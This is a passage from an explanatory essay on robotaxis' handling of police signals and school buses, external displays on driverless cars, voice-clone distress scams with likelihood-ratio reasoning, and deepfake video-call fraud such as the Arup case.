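When traffic lights fail or a road is blocked, a police officer's hand signals replace the usual rules. Pedestrians who cross when the officer waves them on assume that every driver has understood the signal to stop. *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD found in late 2024 that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' signals.

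WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* draws on a recording of a private meeting with NHTSA in March 2026, at which Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said that Waymo's cars often fail to recognise or respond to hand signals. Austin's emergency services told the city council that the cars had particular trouble with signals from officers on motorcycles. San Francisco's head of emergency management, Mary Ellen Carroll, reported "backsliding" in the cars' behaviour and more traffic violations. Waymo answered that it values such feedback and has trained more than 35,000 emergency responders in person.

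Both accounts can be true, because a review can establish that a car is able to read a signal while officers remember the times it didn't. Neither account gives a failure rate, and neither does Austin's public log. The Austin Chronicle reports 248 incidents in the log since 2023, including cases where automated vehicles ignored police directions, but the city hasn't independently verified them.

The most common complaint is that the cars freeze. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes how an officer had to climb into a Waymo in March and drive it out of an ambulance's way after a mass shooting in Austin. A frozen car is unlikely to hit a pedestrian, but sometimes a car moves when it shouldn't. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Austin in May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped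 and waited for a gap, which would have been right at an ordinary junction, but it entered at about the time that another car came through on an officer's instruction. They collided at low speed, with no reported injuries.

By July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, saw a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, he cites cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Waymo also filed a recall with NHTSA in 2026 because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. The company has restricted freeway driving while it works on a remedy.

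All this evidence comes from police and other emergency services. But crossing guards also depend on a raised hand or a sign, and they work where the pedestrians are children. The accounts from Austin give reason to doubt that every driverless car will obey a crossing guard, though they can't show how often a car would fail to.

### Other companies' cars

A pedestrian who is used to Waymos may expect the same behavior from any car with an empty driver's seat. That is risky because each company writes its own software, so Waymo's 271 million miles are not evidence that Tesla's cars are safe or unsafe. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. The petitioner's evidence includes three links to video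 footage, which can't show how often the cars speed. The allegation is unproven, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further.

### Why a good average can hide a bad situation

A low injury rate is an average over every street and hour, so it can hide situations where driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers would have happened beside stopped school buses. If driverless cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers beside those buses and 95% safer everywhere else, they would cause six crashes at the buses and between four and five elsewhere, about 11 in all. That would be 89% fewer pedestrian injury crashes overall, even though children getting off the bus would face triple the danger.

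Waymo's real record at school buses is not known to be nearly that bad. None of the 12 citations involved a collision, so none affected the injury statistics. When a car passes a bus a few seconds after a child has crossed, the statistics count the drive as miles without an injury.

Human drivers also fail in some situations, but people have had a century to learn which ones. Parents know about drunk drivers on Friday nights and drivers who look at their phones, and a car that is weaving or speeding gives some warning. Software fails in less familiar situations. Philip Koopman, an expert on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that this is where machine learning is at its worst. A person on the pavement can't tell which situations are new to the software, and wouldn't expect a stopped school bus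 to be one of them.

The software also changes. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had cleared its front end on a crosswalk. He guessed correctly that the company had made its cars more aggressive. One human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to the other drivers on the road within a week, but the September 2025 release gave a whole fleet the same fault at school buses without changing how the cars looked.

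## Lights, words and sounds meant to replace a driver's signals

From the kerb, a driverless car that has detected a pedestrian looks much like one that hasn't. Manufacturers can signal the difference with lights, text or sounds on the outside of the car. Engineers call these external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs, and Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013. People generally like external displays and feel safer with them. On a road with more than one lane, though, a display that gives correct information about its own car can lead someone into the path of another car.

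### Messages about the car and instructions to the pedestrian

A display can give information about the car, for example that it is driving itself, has detected someone, or is about to give way. It can also give the pedestrian an instruction, such as "Walk".

Pedestrians often prefer displays that give instructions, such as "Walk", because they are quick to read and easy to understand. Researchers who have reviewed the field mostly advise against them. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, give the main reason: several people may see the same display, and an instruction that suits one of them may be wrong for another. A "Walk" sign meant for an adult at the kerb is also visible to a child on the opposite pavement, who has different traffic to cross. Another objection is that the car may not detect every danger. It can correctly predict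 that it will stop and still miss a motorcycle coming up in the next lane, which would make "Walk" bad advice even though "Braking" would still be true.

*Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, the survey of 153 people, hints at how instructions change behaviour. Participants first said how they would cross in front of a driverless car without a display, then how they would cross in front of one with a speedometer, a label, a loudspeaker, and text and a walking figure that advised them when to cross. The number who would cross as soon as they saw the car, the riskiest option offered, rose from one to 13. The share who would wait for it to stop before crossing in front fell from 41% to 30%, and 80% said they felt safer. The participants were responding to a written scenario, so their answers show what they expected of the display.

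### What 620 publications agree on

Tran and colleagues analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 on external displays, of which 424 concerned pedestrians. Lights were the most common design, followed by screens. Other designs included sounds, animated eyes and crosswalks projected onto the road.

Researchers agree that pedestrians need some way to tell what a driverless car will do, that they get most of this information from the car's movement, and that any added message should be simple and describe the vehicle. They disagree about whether an added message is necessary. Sceptics argue that people already go by movement, so they don't need another signal, and that displays distract pedestrians from the traffic. Supporters reply that road users want displays, and that a light can show things that movement can't, such as whether a person is driving.

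Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, say a display ought to help most when a car begins to slow, because pedestrians can't tell from the kerb whether it is giving way, approaching cautiously or responding to something it is unsure about. In their virtual-reality experiment, 40 people encountered cars with a pulsing cyan light that signalled an intention to yield. Participants felt safer with the light, trusted the cars more and found the task less demanding. But the researchers studied only encounters in which the car gave way, so the extra trust was always justified, and the experiment can't show how that trust would affect people facing a car that keeps going.

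Virtual-reality studies tend to clearly favour displays, while trials with real vehicles produce mixed results. Tran and colleagues point to a difference in measurement, with laboratory studies recording reaction times and accuracy and studies in traffic often relying on participants' opinions. The virtual street is also unusually simple. Most experiments have one pedestrian and one automated car, so the display is the most interesting thing in view, and a mistake hurts nobody. Only ten publications in the review dealt with places where automated vehicles were already running or being tested on the road, and fourteen dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals or excessive trust.

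### A crossing with two lanes

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* Forty-five people wearing virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes crossed a simulated street with driverless cars in two lanes. The cars came at 14.4 km/h (about 9 mph), four seconds apart, and in every trial the cars in only one lane gave way. Each lane's cars showed nothing, a message about the vehicle ("Braking" or "Driving"), or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). Each participant made 18 crossings, one for each combination of the two lanes' displays and the lane that yielded.

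Suppose a car in the far lane has stopped and shows "Walk", while cars with no display keep coming in the near lane. At four metres a second and four seconds apart, their front bumpers are 16 metres from each other. A car about 4.5 metres long leaves a gap of 11.5 metres, which the next car covers in 2.9 seconds. An adult takes about 2.7 seconds to walk across a lane, so the gap is just long enough for someone who steps out the moment the rear bumper passes. A pedestrian who spends half a second of that gap reading "Walk" will still be in the lane when the next car arrives.

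The sign is accurate, since the car showing it has stopped, but it gives no information about cars in the near lane. Participants often treated it as if it covered the whole road. Ye and colleagues counted a person as misled if they spent unusually little time both watching the cars that weren't yielding and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the yielding cars had no display. By that measure, "Walk" on the far-lane car misled 53% of participants, while "Braking" on the same car misled 11%.

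The same thing happened with the lanes reversed. When the near car stopped and the far cars kept going without a display, "Walk" misled 42% of participants and "Braking" misled 16%. The results were less clear when both sets of cars had displays, as the table of Ye and colleagues' misjudgement rates shows.

| Which car yielded, and its display | Other car: no display | Other car: "Driving" | Other car: "Stop" |
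|---|---|---|---|
| Near car, "Braking" | 16% | 29% | 31% |
| Near car, "Walk" | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| Far car, "Braking" | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| Far car, "Walk" | 53% | 9% | 47% |

Across all twelve cells, "Walk" misled people in 27% of trials and "Braking" in 17%, but a message about the vehicle was not always safer. With displays in both lanes, "Braking" on the near car misled about 30% of participants and "Walk" only 4%. The most worrying figure is at the bottom right of the table. Even when the car about to pass in front of the participants showed "Stop", a distant "Walk" misled almost half of them. When the near car showed "Driving" instead, that fell to 9%. This may be because "Walk" and "Stop" are both orders to the pedestrian, who has to choose between them, while "Driving" is plainly about the car. Each cell's figure comes from the same 45 people, so small differences between cells mean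 little.

Eye tracking showed that, without displays, participants spent 17% of the time they looked at cars before crossing on the far lane. This rose to 27% when the far cars showed an instruction and 34% when they showed a message about the vehicle. People who spent a larger share on the far lane had more close calls in the near lane. Messages about the vehicle drew more looks than instructions but usually misled fewer people, so "Walk" probably caused trouble less by distracting people than by leading them to decide too early that it was safe to cross.

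Displays also reduced participants' safety margin, measured as the time between a person leaving a car's path and the car reaching that point. The researchers treated anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. In the near lane the margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with them. People did save time when only one lane had displays. They waited 11.7 seconds before crossing when there were no displays, and 7.6 seconds when only cars in the near lane displayed instructions. With displays in both lanes they waited 13 to 15 seconds, and their margin in the near lane was still smaller than without displays.

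Participants were 20 to 28 years old, nearly all were postgraduates, and each crossed alone. The researchers had told them to pay attention to any information on the cars, an instruction pedestrians don't get on a real street. Because the cars in the two lanes always behaved differently, the experiment shows what can happen in that situation but not how often it occurs. In real traffic, a driverless car in the next lane would usually brake for someone in front of it. A human driver there might not see the pedestrian until they came out from behind the stopped car, much as the girl in Santa Monica came out from behind an SUV.

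### Displays already on the road

Carmakers have shown prototypes with animated eyes, a smiling front grille and a laser that writes "Stop!" on the road. The driverless cars that carry passengers use much plainer signals. Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Waymo fitted a lighted dome to the roof in 2020 to help riders find their car. By 2023 the dome could also warn that people were crossing or that passengers were getting in and out, and tell cyclists about an opening door. The crossing warning is useful to drivers behind or beside the car, who may be a greater danger to the person crossing than the car itself.

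Mercedes-Benz has approval in California and Nevada for turquoise lamps that show when its Drive Pilot system is driving. A review by Tran and colleagues found no widely used displays on Baidu's and Pony.ai's robotaxis in China. Those cars signal mainly through movement, while WeRide's sound an ordinary horn. The review covers only publications in English, so it may have missed some Chinese practice.

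### Rules for marker lamps

Regulators are concentrating on the simplest message, a lamp that shows the automated system is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued a recommended practice for these lamps in 2019. Most official drafts since then use a blue-green colour, called cyan or turquoise, that ordinary car lights don't use.

Experts are still negotiating rules for automated driving system (ADS) marker lamps at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft from an international group of lighting experts, would make front and rear lamps mandatory and forbid manual switching. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a later draft that sets requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps and may let countries prohibit them. The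 site reports that experts were still sending in comments for a meeting on 26 November 2026.

China has moved faster because some manufacturers had put "little blue lights" on cars with driver-assistance systems, which the person at the wheel must still supervise. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) reports that China barred these lights on newly certified passenger cars from 27 July 2026. In October, the industry ministry issued a draft standard that would allow blue-green marker lamps only on vehicles with automation at Level 3 or above, where the system drives without constant supervision (新华网, *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用*, 2026). The lamps would turn on and off automatically with the system. According to 刘 (2026), in *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标！L3级及以上自动驾驶拟启用蓝绿色标志灯*, the draft would also ban text on lamps, apart from logos,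 and light patterns that form expressive faces. The proposed starting date is 1 January 2028.

Wang Yu, the secretary-general of a Chinese industry association, told the same newspaper that the lamp should show who is responsible rather than advertise a feature. This matters to pedestrians as well as lawyers, because a blue light on a car that a person is supervising would lead pedestrians to ignore the driver, whose glance is still a useful signal.

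In October 2026, the US regulator NHTSA proposed allowing steady cyan lamps that come on only when nobody is expected to watch the road. Potter notes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that the lamps would be optional, so a driverless car without them would still be legal. The rule is not final.

Marker lamps would be much more useful if they were mandatory. In the earlier example of a street where half the cars drove themselves, a look from the driver's seat had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. If every self-driving car had a marker lamp, a look from a car without one would regain its full ratio of 4. If only half of them had lamps, the ratio would rise to just 2.3. Even if every self-driving car had a lamp, it would not show whether the car will stop, which is what a pedestrian most needs to know.

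### Blind and deaf pedestrians

Marker lamps don't help blind pedestrians. Tran and colleagues counted only 11 publications that focused on disability of any kind. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other signals. In the survey of 153 people, participants ranked the loudspeaker as the least necessary part of the display, but in many written comments they described it as important for people who can't see.

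Traffic noise can drown out spoken messages, and when several cars speak at once, a listener may not know which one has stopped or whom it is addressing. Ye and colleagues' result is especially worrying for blind pedestrians. A blind person who hears "Walk" from one car can't look at the next lane to check, and the voice may cover the sound of a car coming. "Stopping" is at least a narrower claim than "Walk." Vibrating devices avoid the noise problem but help only people who carry them. Waymo plays a melody to help riders with low vision find their car, but that is a different problem from helping people cross in front of one.

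Deaf pedestrians can read lights and text, but they can't hear a horn, a spoken warning or the beeping of a reversing car. A display that adds important information only by sound excludes them, just as a signal that uses only light excludes blind people. Giving the same message both visually and by sound would help, as long as the message is only about that one car.

Blind people had a similar argument in the twentieth century, when engineers introduced pedestrian crossings with sounds. Major American organisations of blind people disagreed about whether the sounds were needed, partly because a poor installation could encourage false confidence. The debate eventually shifted to which crossings should have them and what kind of sound to use.

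### Judge the movement in every lane

The evidence supports judging the movement of the vehicle in each lane separately, whether or not it has a display, and treating any light or message as information about that one car. The nearest car should have stopped, or be far enough away to leave time to spare. Before stepping past a stopped car, a pedestrian should pause at its far edge and look for traffic in the next lane, even if the stopped car shows "Walk".

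Support for the rule is indirect, because Ye and colleagues didn't teach it to anyone. In their data, people who looked longer at the cars in the near lane had fewer serious conflicts there. People who expressed more trust in automated cars or their displays had more of these conflicts, while those who said they understood displays better had fewer. In this group, 72% trusted displays to improve safety, but only 38% said they understood them or had come across them before.

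A car's movement can also mislead. Waiting until a slowing car stops completely removes some doubt, but a driverless car may still set off again. The rule also requires a clear view, which a small child beside a tall vehicle doesn't have, and a blind pedestrian can follow it only if they can hear that the car has stopped. On a wide, busy road, someone who follows it strictly may wait a very long time. Traffic lights, which stop the other lanes, or an island in the middle, which lets people cross fewer lanes at once, would help that person more.

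## "I recognise this voice": cloned voices and emergency calls

Families have long treated a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of identity. Voice cloning has made that unsafe, because someone else can now call in a relative's voice. One use of cloning is the distress scam, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone holding that relative captive, and demands money at once.

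### How people recognise a voice

Recognising a relative's voice and comparing two strangers' voices are separate skills. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a large test of how people and software judge who is speaking, summarises earlier research which found that listeners recognise familiar voices from long-term memory but have to compare the sounds of unfamiliar ones, which they do much less accurately.

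A person's voice also varies. Even a slight rise in pitch can make listeners hear a different person, and people who don't know a speaker often mistake two recordings of them for two people. Those who know the speaker make this mistake less often. A mother has heard her daughter with a cold, half asleep and shouting over traffic, so she accepts a wide range of sounds as her daughter's voice. That tolerance probably also makes her more likely to accept an imitation that is slightly off.

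Voices are harder to recognise over the telephone. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which is enough to follow speech but loses some of the detail that distinguishes one voice from another. Mobile calls often carry a wider range, but a weak signal or traffic noise can obscure the extra detail. Noise may affect clones less than real voices. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that two British researchers found clones easier to understand in a noisy environment than the people they copied.

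Fear affects both how a caller sounds and how carefully the listener judges the voice. A terrified person usually sounds higher and rougher than normal, and few parents have heard their grown-up children scream, so a mother who notices something odd can attribute it to her daughter's fear or a bad line. The caller has also told her whose voice to expect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reviews listening experiments and concludes that both prior information and audio quality can change what people decide. A frightened mother also has less attention to spare than a laboratory listener whose only task is to listen. For this reason, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, suspect that people are easier to fool in real life than in their experiments.

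### What cloning software does

Cloning software takes a recording of someone speaking, extracts what is distinctive about the sound, and then reads out any text in that voice, including words the person never said. The recording can come from a video on social media.

Cloning a voice takes little money or skill. Barrington and colleagues mention a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. They also describe the fake call of January 2024 in which President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. The man who made the audio received $150. The psychologist Nadine Lavan says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that cloning voices for her research took "minimal expertise, only a few minutes of voice recordings, and almost no money".

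Some companies report cloning voices from much shorter recordings. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech produced an "85% match" to the speaker. A match score doesn't measure how many relatives the clone would fool. Researchers have to play clones to people to find that out.

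### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues ran the most useful test for a family, because they asked listeners who was speaking as well as whether the voice was real. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans, using each speaker's first two recorded answers. Then 304 people listened to pairs of clips with different wording and judged whether both came from the same person. The clips averaged 5.4 seconds. The researchers didn't tell the listeners that some of the voices were synthetic.

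When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one was a clone, the median listener gave that answer 83% of the time. When the clips came from two people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so the listeners weren't answering "same person" to every pair.

Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew what to listen for and had heard examples of both. They still identified only 61% of the clones, when guessing would have identified half, and they mistook a third of the real voices for clones.

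Longer clips and unscripted speech made this second task easier. In a follow-up with 30 more listeners, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips, 77% on unscripted ones and 83% on clips that combined the two, although the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that someone who suspects a clone should keep the caller talking with open-ended questions. That may help a listener who already wonders whether the voice is synthetic, but it may not help one who is trying to decide whether the caller is her daughter, because longer clips in the first experiment made people more likely to answer "same person".

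Listeners often said they had relied on background noise, but the amount of noise made no measurable difference to how well they did. Only six clips were judged correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real recordings with audible background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah".

Listeners did even worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned 40 voices, each from about four minutes of speech, and asked 50 people in the UK to label clips as human or AI-generated. People labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference that chance could explain. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. But the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, so the real voices had lost the kind of detail that gave away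 Barrington's six. A live conversation should be somewhat easier to judge, but a fraudster who only plays a short recording can edit it in the same way.

The same study also found that good fakes made people doubt real voices, which matters for honest callers. When Lavan and colleagues mixed the 40 real voices with generic synthetic voices, which copied nobody in particular and were easier to spot, listeners labelled 81% of the real voices as human. When listeners heard the same real recordings mixed with clones, the figure fell to 62%.

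Tang and Groh's test is the largest and most recent. They played clips of 100 American public figures to 1,290 listeners, who judged whether two clips came from the same speaker. Listeners accepted a clone as the original speaker 59% of the time, compared with Barrington's 83%, but they were also worse at judging real voices. They matched two genuine recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, and took two different speakers for one person 26% of the time. This is probably because the real clips came from different interviews and podcasts. When Tang and Groh used two parts of the same recording, listeners matched them 91% of the time. Recognising someone who calls from a stranger's phone at the roadside is more like matching clips from different recordings than clips from the same one.

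In another study that the Acoustical Society of America describes, Bottalico and colleagues cloned the voices of six healthy speakers and six with dysphonia, a condition that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. Listeners found the clones of the dysphonic voices easier to identify as AI because the software had smoothed out the roughness. Sobbing also roughens a voice, so cloned crying might sound unconvincing too, but the study didn't test that.

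### Voices people know well

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people listening to strangers. Tang and Groh's listeners could name the speaker in about 22% of trials, but a parent knows a daughter's voice much better than a viewer knows an actor's from interviews.

Parents may do better, because people seem to notice when a copy of a voice they know is poor. Lavan and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which listeners rated clones of strangers' voices as warmer and more competent than the real recordings. With familiar voices, including the listener's own, favourable ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the real person.

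But a parent on the phone hears one voice and compares it with memory rather than with a second clip, while allowing for the effects of the phone line and the crying. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice has the timbre of someone they know. None of these experiments played parents a clone of their own child in distress, which would be hard to do ethically, so the figure for parents could be well above or below Barrington's 83%.

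### What a familiar voice is worth now

Suppose a woman rings from an unknown number, says she is the listener's daughter and asks for money. Before considering the voice, the listener thinks she is equally likely to be the daughter or an impostor. Suppose also that a real daughter sounds like herself on 90% of such calls and that, before voice cloning, an impostor sounded like her on 2%. The likelihood ratio is then 90 divided by 2, or 45, and a listener who recognises the voice can be 98% sure that the caller is the daughter.

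If the impostor has a clone that passes 80% of the time, the ratio falls to 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1. The listener can now be only 53% sure, up from 50% before the caller spoke. The 80% is rounded from Barrington's result, while the 90%, the 2% and the even odds are illustrative.

The two large experiments provide measured values for every input except the starting odds. The "impostors" in their pairs were real people with similar voices or backgrounds who weren't trying to imitate anyone.

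| Inputs | Real speaker accepted | Other person accepted | Clone accepted | Ratio without clones | Ratio with clones | Belief from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked call | 90% | 2% | 80% | 45 | 1.1 | 98%, falling to 53% |
| Barrington and colleagues (medians) | 100% | 11% | 83% | 9 | 1.2 | 90%, falling to 55% |
| Tang and Groh | 69% | 26% | 59% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 73%, falling to 54% |

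The rows differ in how reliable the cue used to be. A short clip of a stranger was never strong evidence, and the laboratory figures surely understate what a mother could once conclude from her daughter's voice. But the cue now provides little evidence in any row, with a ratio barely above 1 in each.

This assumes that every impostor uses a clone. If only one in ten did, and the other nine still passed 2% of the time, impostors overall would pass about 10% of the time. The ratio would be about 9, and the listener could still be 90% sure. If half of them used clones, the ratio would be 2.2 and the listener could be only 69% sure. The cue is therefore losing its value gradually as more impostors use clones, and the people they call can't tell how many do.

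### A kidnapping that never happened

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, received a distress call one morning in May. Arshad's account, which draws on her interview with ABC7 News, shows what persuaded her at each stage.

The call came from an unknown number, which would normally be a reason for doubt. But the man on the line claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and a real kidnapper would also call from a number she didn't know.

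Then he played what sounded like her daughter, crying, apologising and telling her mother she loved her. "It was my daughter's voice having an absolute panic attack," Del Mastro said. The crying suggested that someone was in danger, and the copied voice seemed to show it was her daughter, so she believed a stranger's claim. The sound then cut off before she could ask a question. Cutting it off also kept the clip short, and listeners are worst at spotting fakes in short clips.

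After that, the caller no longer needed the voice. He told Del Mastro not to speak, to get dressed and to leave immediately, and he asked whether anyone was with her. A second person in the room might have thought to phone her daughter, and silence and hurry kept Del Mastro from doing it herself. She followed instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. In that time she got no new evidence that he had her daughter. She had settled that question at the start, much as people in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's examples stopped searching at the first cue that gave an answer.

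The scammer told Del Mastro that her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro didn't find her there, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

Martinez police are investigating, and Del Mastro doesn't expect to recover the money. The account relies on her recognising the voice, so it can't prove that the caller used a clone. Criminals staged fake kidnappings by phone long before AI, with an accomplice sobbing in the background, and a terrified parent could mistake that voice for her child's. Cloning makes the scam more convincing, but the scam can work without it.

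When a child's life seems to be at stake, weak evidence is enough to justify paying, so a parent need not be gullible to pay. Suppose that just one such call in 100 is a real kidnapping. Before cloning, with a likelihood ratio of 45, recognising the voice would have raised the probability to about 31%. With clones, it rises only to about 1.1%. Even at 1.1%, if paying would free the daughter, a parent who hands over $5,400 is paying the equivalent of about $480,000 for each life saved, and many parents would pay more than that.

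Paying was the wrong choice because a better option was available. There was nothing to lose by ringing the daughter's own number, and an answer from her at work is far stronger evidence than any voice on the kidnapper's line. The caller's orders were meant to prevent that call.

### How much money is involved

Cases like this get a lot of attention, but they account for a small part of the money people lose to fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it separates out complaints that mention AI, of which there were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of total losses.

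Fake investments account for $632 million of that. Some of these schemes use AI-made videos and voices of celebrities or company bosses, whose voices victims know only from the media. Business email fraud, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payments, accounts for $30 million across only 135 complaints. It can also involve cloned voices, as when a "chief executive" phones to approve a transfer. Romance and similar frauds account for $19 million.

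Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to distress scams. That is at most about 0.6% of the AI-linked losses, since the FBI doesn't say that all of these calls involved AI.

These numbers may be too high or too low because a complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI. The count leaves out victims who never suspected a clone and includes those who wrongly blamed one.

Surveys pick up unreported fraud. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), based on a representative sample of 5,173 American adults, estimates that scams cost individuals about $68 billion in 2025. Respondents said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio of a real person), though Gallup notes that victims may find AI hard to detect. The 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost, and it covers every use of AI, including chatbots and fake pictures, so it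 is weak evidence about cloned voices.

Gallup also asked whom the scammers had pretended to be. The most common answers were tech support staff (19%), bank employees (15%), officials or police (14%) and financial advisers (13%). Victims seldom know what these people sound like, so most of this fraud doesn't depend on a familiar voice.

Under-reporting is a fair objection to the FBI's low figure for distress scams, but adjusting for it still gives a small total. In Gallup's survey, 7% of scams were reported to federal law enforcement. If the same were true of distress scams, the real losses would be about $71 million, or a tenth of one percent of $68 billion. Embarrassment may make victims of distress scams less likely to report them, but Gallup found that people report large losses more often than small ones.

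Larger estimates exist, but they need care. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The federation's overall estimate is about seven times the FBI's total, and $6.3 billion is the FBI's AI figure multiplied by the same factor. The federation appears to assume that victims under-report AI fraud at the same rate as other fraud, which nobody has measured.

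There is a good case that public warnings exaggerate how much money people lose to scammers who clone a relative's voice. Someone with an hour to protect an elderly parent would probably do more good by talking about investment offers and callers who claim to be from the bank.

Financial losses don't capture all the harm, though. The $5,400 figure leaves out the five hours Del Mastro spent believing that a cartel had her daughter. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in households hit by any kind of scam said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. The figures also describe 2025, and cloning has become cheaper and better known to criminals since then. Cloning may also harm honest callers. If a daughter really has crashed her car and rings from a stranger's phone, her voice used to be enough to bring help. Lavan's listeners trusted real voices less when good clones were around, which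 suggests that she may now have to convince a sceptical parent first.

### Banks that accept a voice as a password

Some banks also identify callers by voice, using software. The software turns a recording of the caller into a list of numbers describing the voice, compares it with the numbers on file, and accepts the caller's identity if the two are close enough.

Tang and Groh argue that a system that verifies customers by voice would probably accept clones as the customer, including some that a person would hear as somebody else. Developers usually train such systems on recordings labelled with the speaker's name, and a clone is labelled with the name of the person it copies. Tang and Groh tested eleven publicly available speech models. The four most accurate had error rates below 2% when measured against those labels, which they could reach only by accepting nearly every clone as the original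 speaker. Human listeners rejected 41% of the clones.

These were research models rather than banks' own products, and a bank can add software that looks for signs of synthetic speech or ask for a second proof of identity. Tang and Groh suggest training systems on human judgements, so that they also reject the clones that people would reject. Such systems would still let through the clones that people accept, and people accepted most of the clones in the study. Making each clone took just one recording of the speaker, typically about 12 seconds of a public interview or podcast.

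## "I saw their face": video calls and recordings

Someone who doubts a voice on the phone can ask to see the caller on video. Until recently that was a good test, and a better one if several colleagues joined. To fake such a meeting without AI, a gang had to find, pay and trust a double for each colleague, and each double had to move, speak and answer questions like the original.

Doubles seldom pass. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed 24 people 104 short silent clips and asked whether each showed someone introduced beforehand, such as Barack Obama. Some clips showed real look-alikes of Obama, Tom Cruise and Donald Trump, and viewers accepted only 7.7% of these as the real person. If three doubles each had that chance of passing independently, all three would pass about once in 2,000 attempts. Viewers accepted 31.9% of the deepfakes of famous people.

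### The Arup fraud

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to a fake video meeting in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance worker in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction in mid-January, sent in the name of the chief financial officer. The worker suspected phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trusted sender to get money, passwords or access.

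On the video call that followed, Arshad recounts, the worker saw the finance chief and others who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised, and he put his doubts aside. Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes police officer Baron Chan as saying that the scammers had found video and audio of their targets on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices.

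Dezeen reports that the fake finance chief asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The worker made all 15, which averaged about $1.7 million each, and discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Police, who received a report on 29 January, had not previously seen a fake video conference used in this kind of fraud in the city. In May, Arup confirmed that it was the victim (Fortune, 2024).

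The worker's initial suspicion was justified, because an unexpected message had asked for secrecy and then for money. Nothing on the call made that request less suspicious. The faces were evidence only about who was asking, but once he recognised them he seems to have stopped worrying about the request itself. Fifteen secret payments would have warranted checking even if the finance chief had been real.

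### Several faces from one source

The number of colleagues on the screen probably helped to convince him. Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so a few moderately good cues can together be very strong evidence. Suppose the worker thought the request had a 10% chance of being genuine, real colleagues always look right on a call, and a gang's copy of any one colleague looks right 30% of the time. One convincing face then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3. Three independent faces have a combined ratio of about 37, which would raise the chance that the request was genuine from 10% to about 80%.

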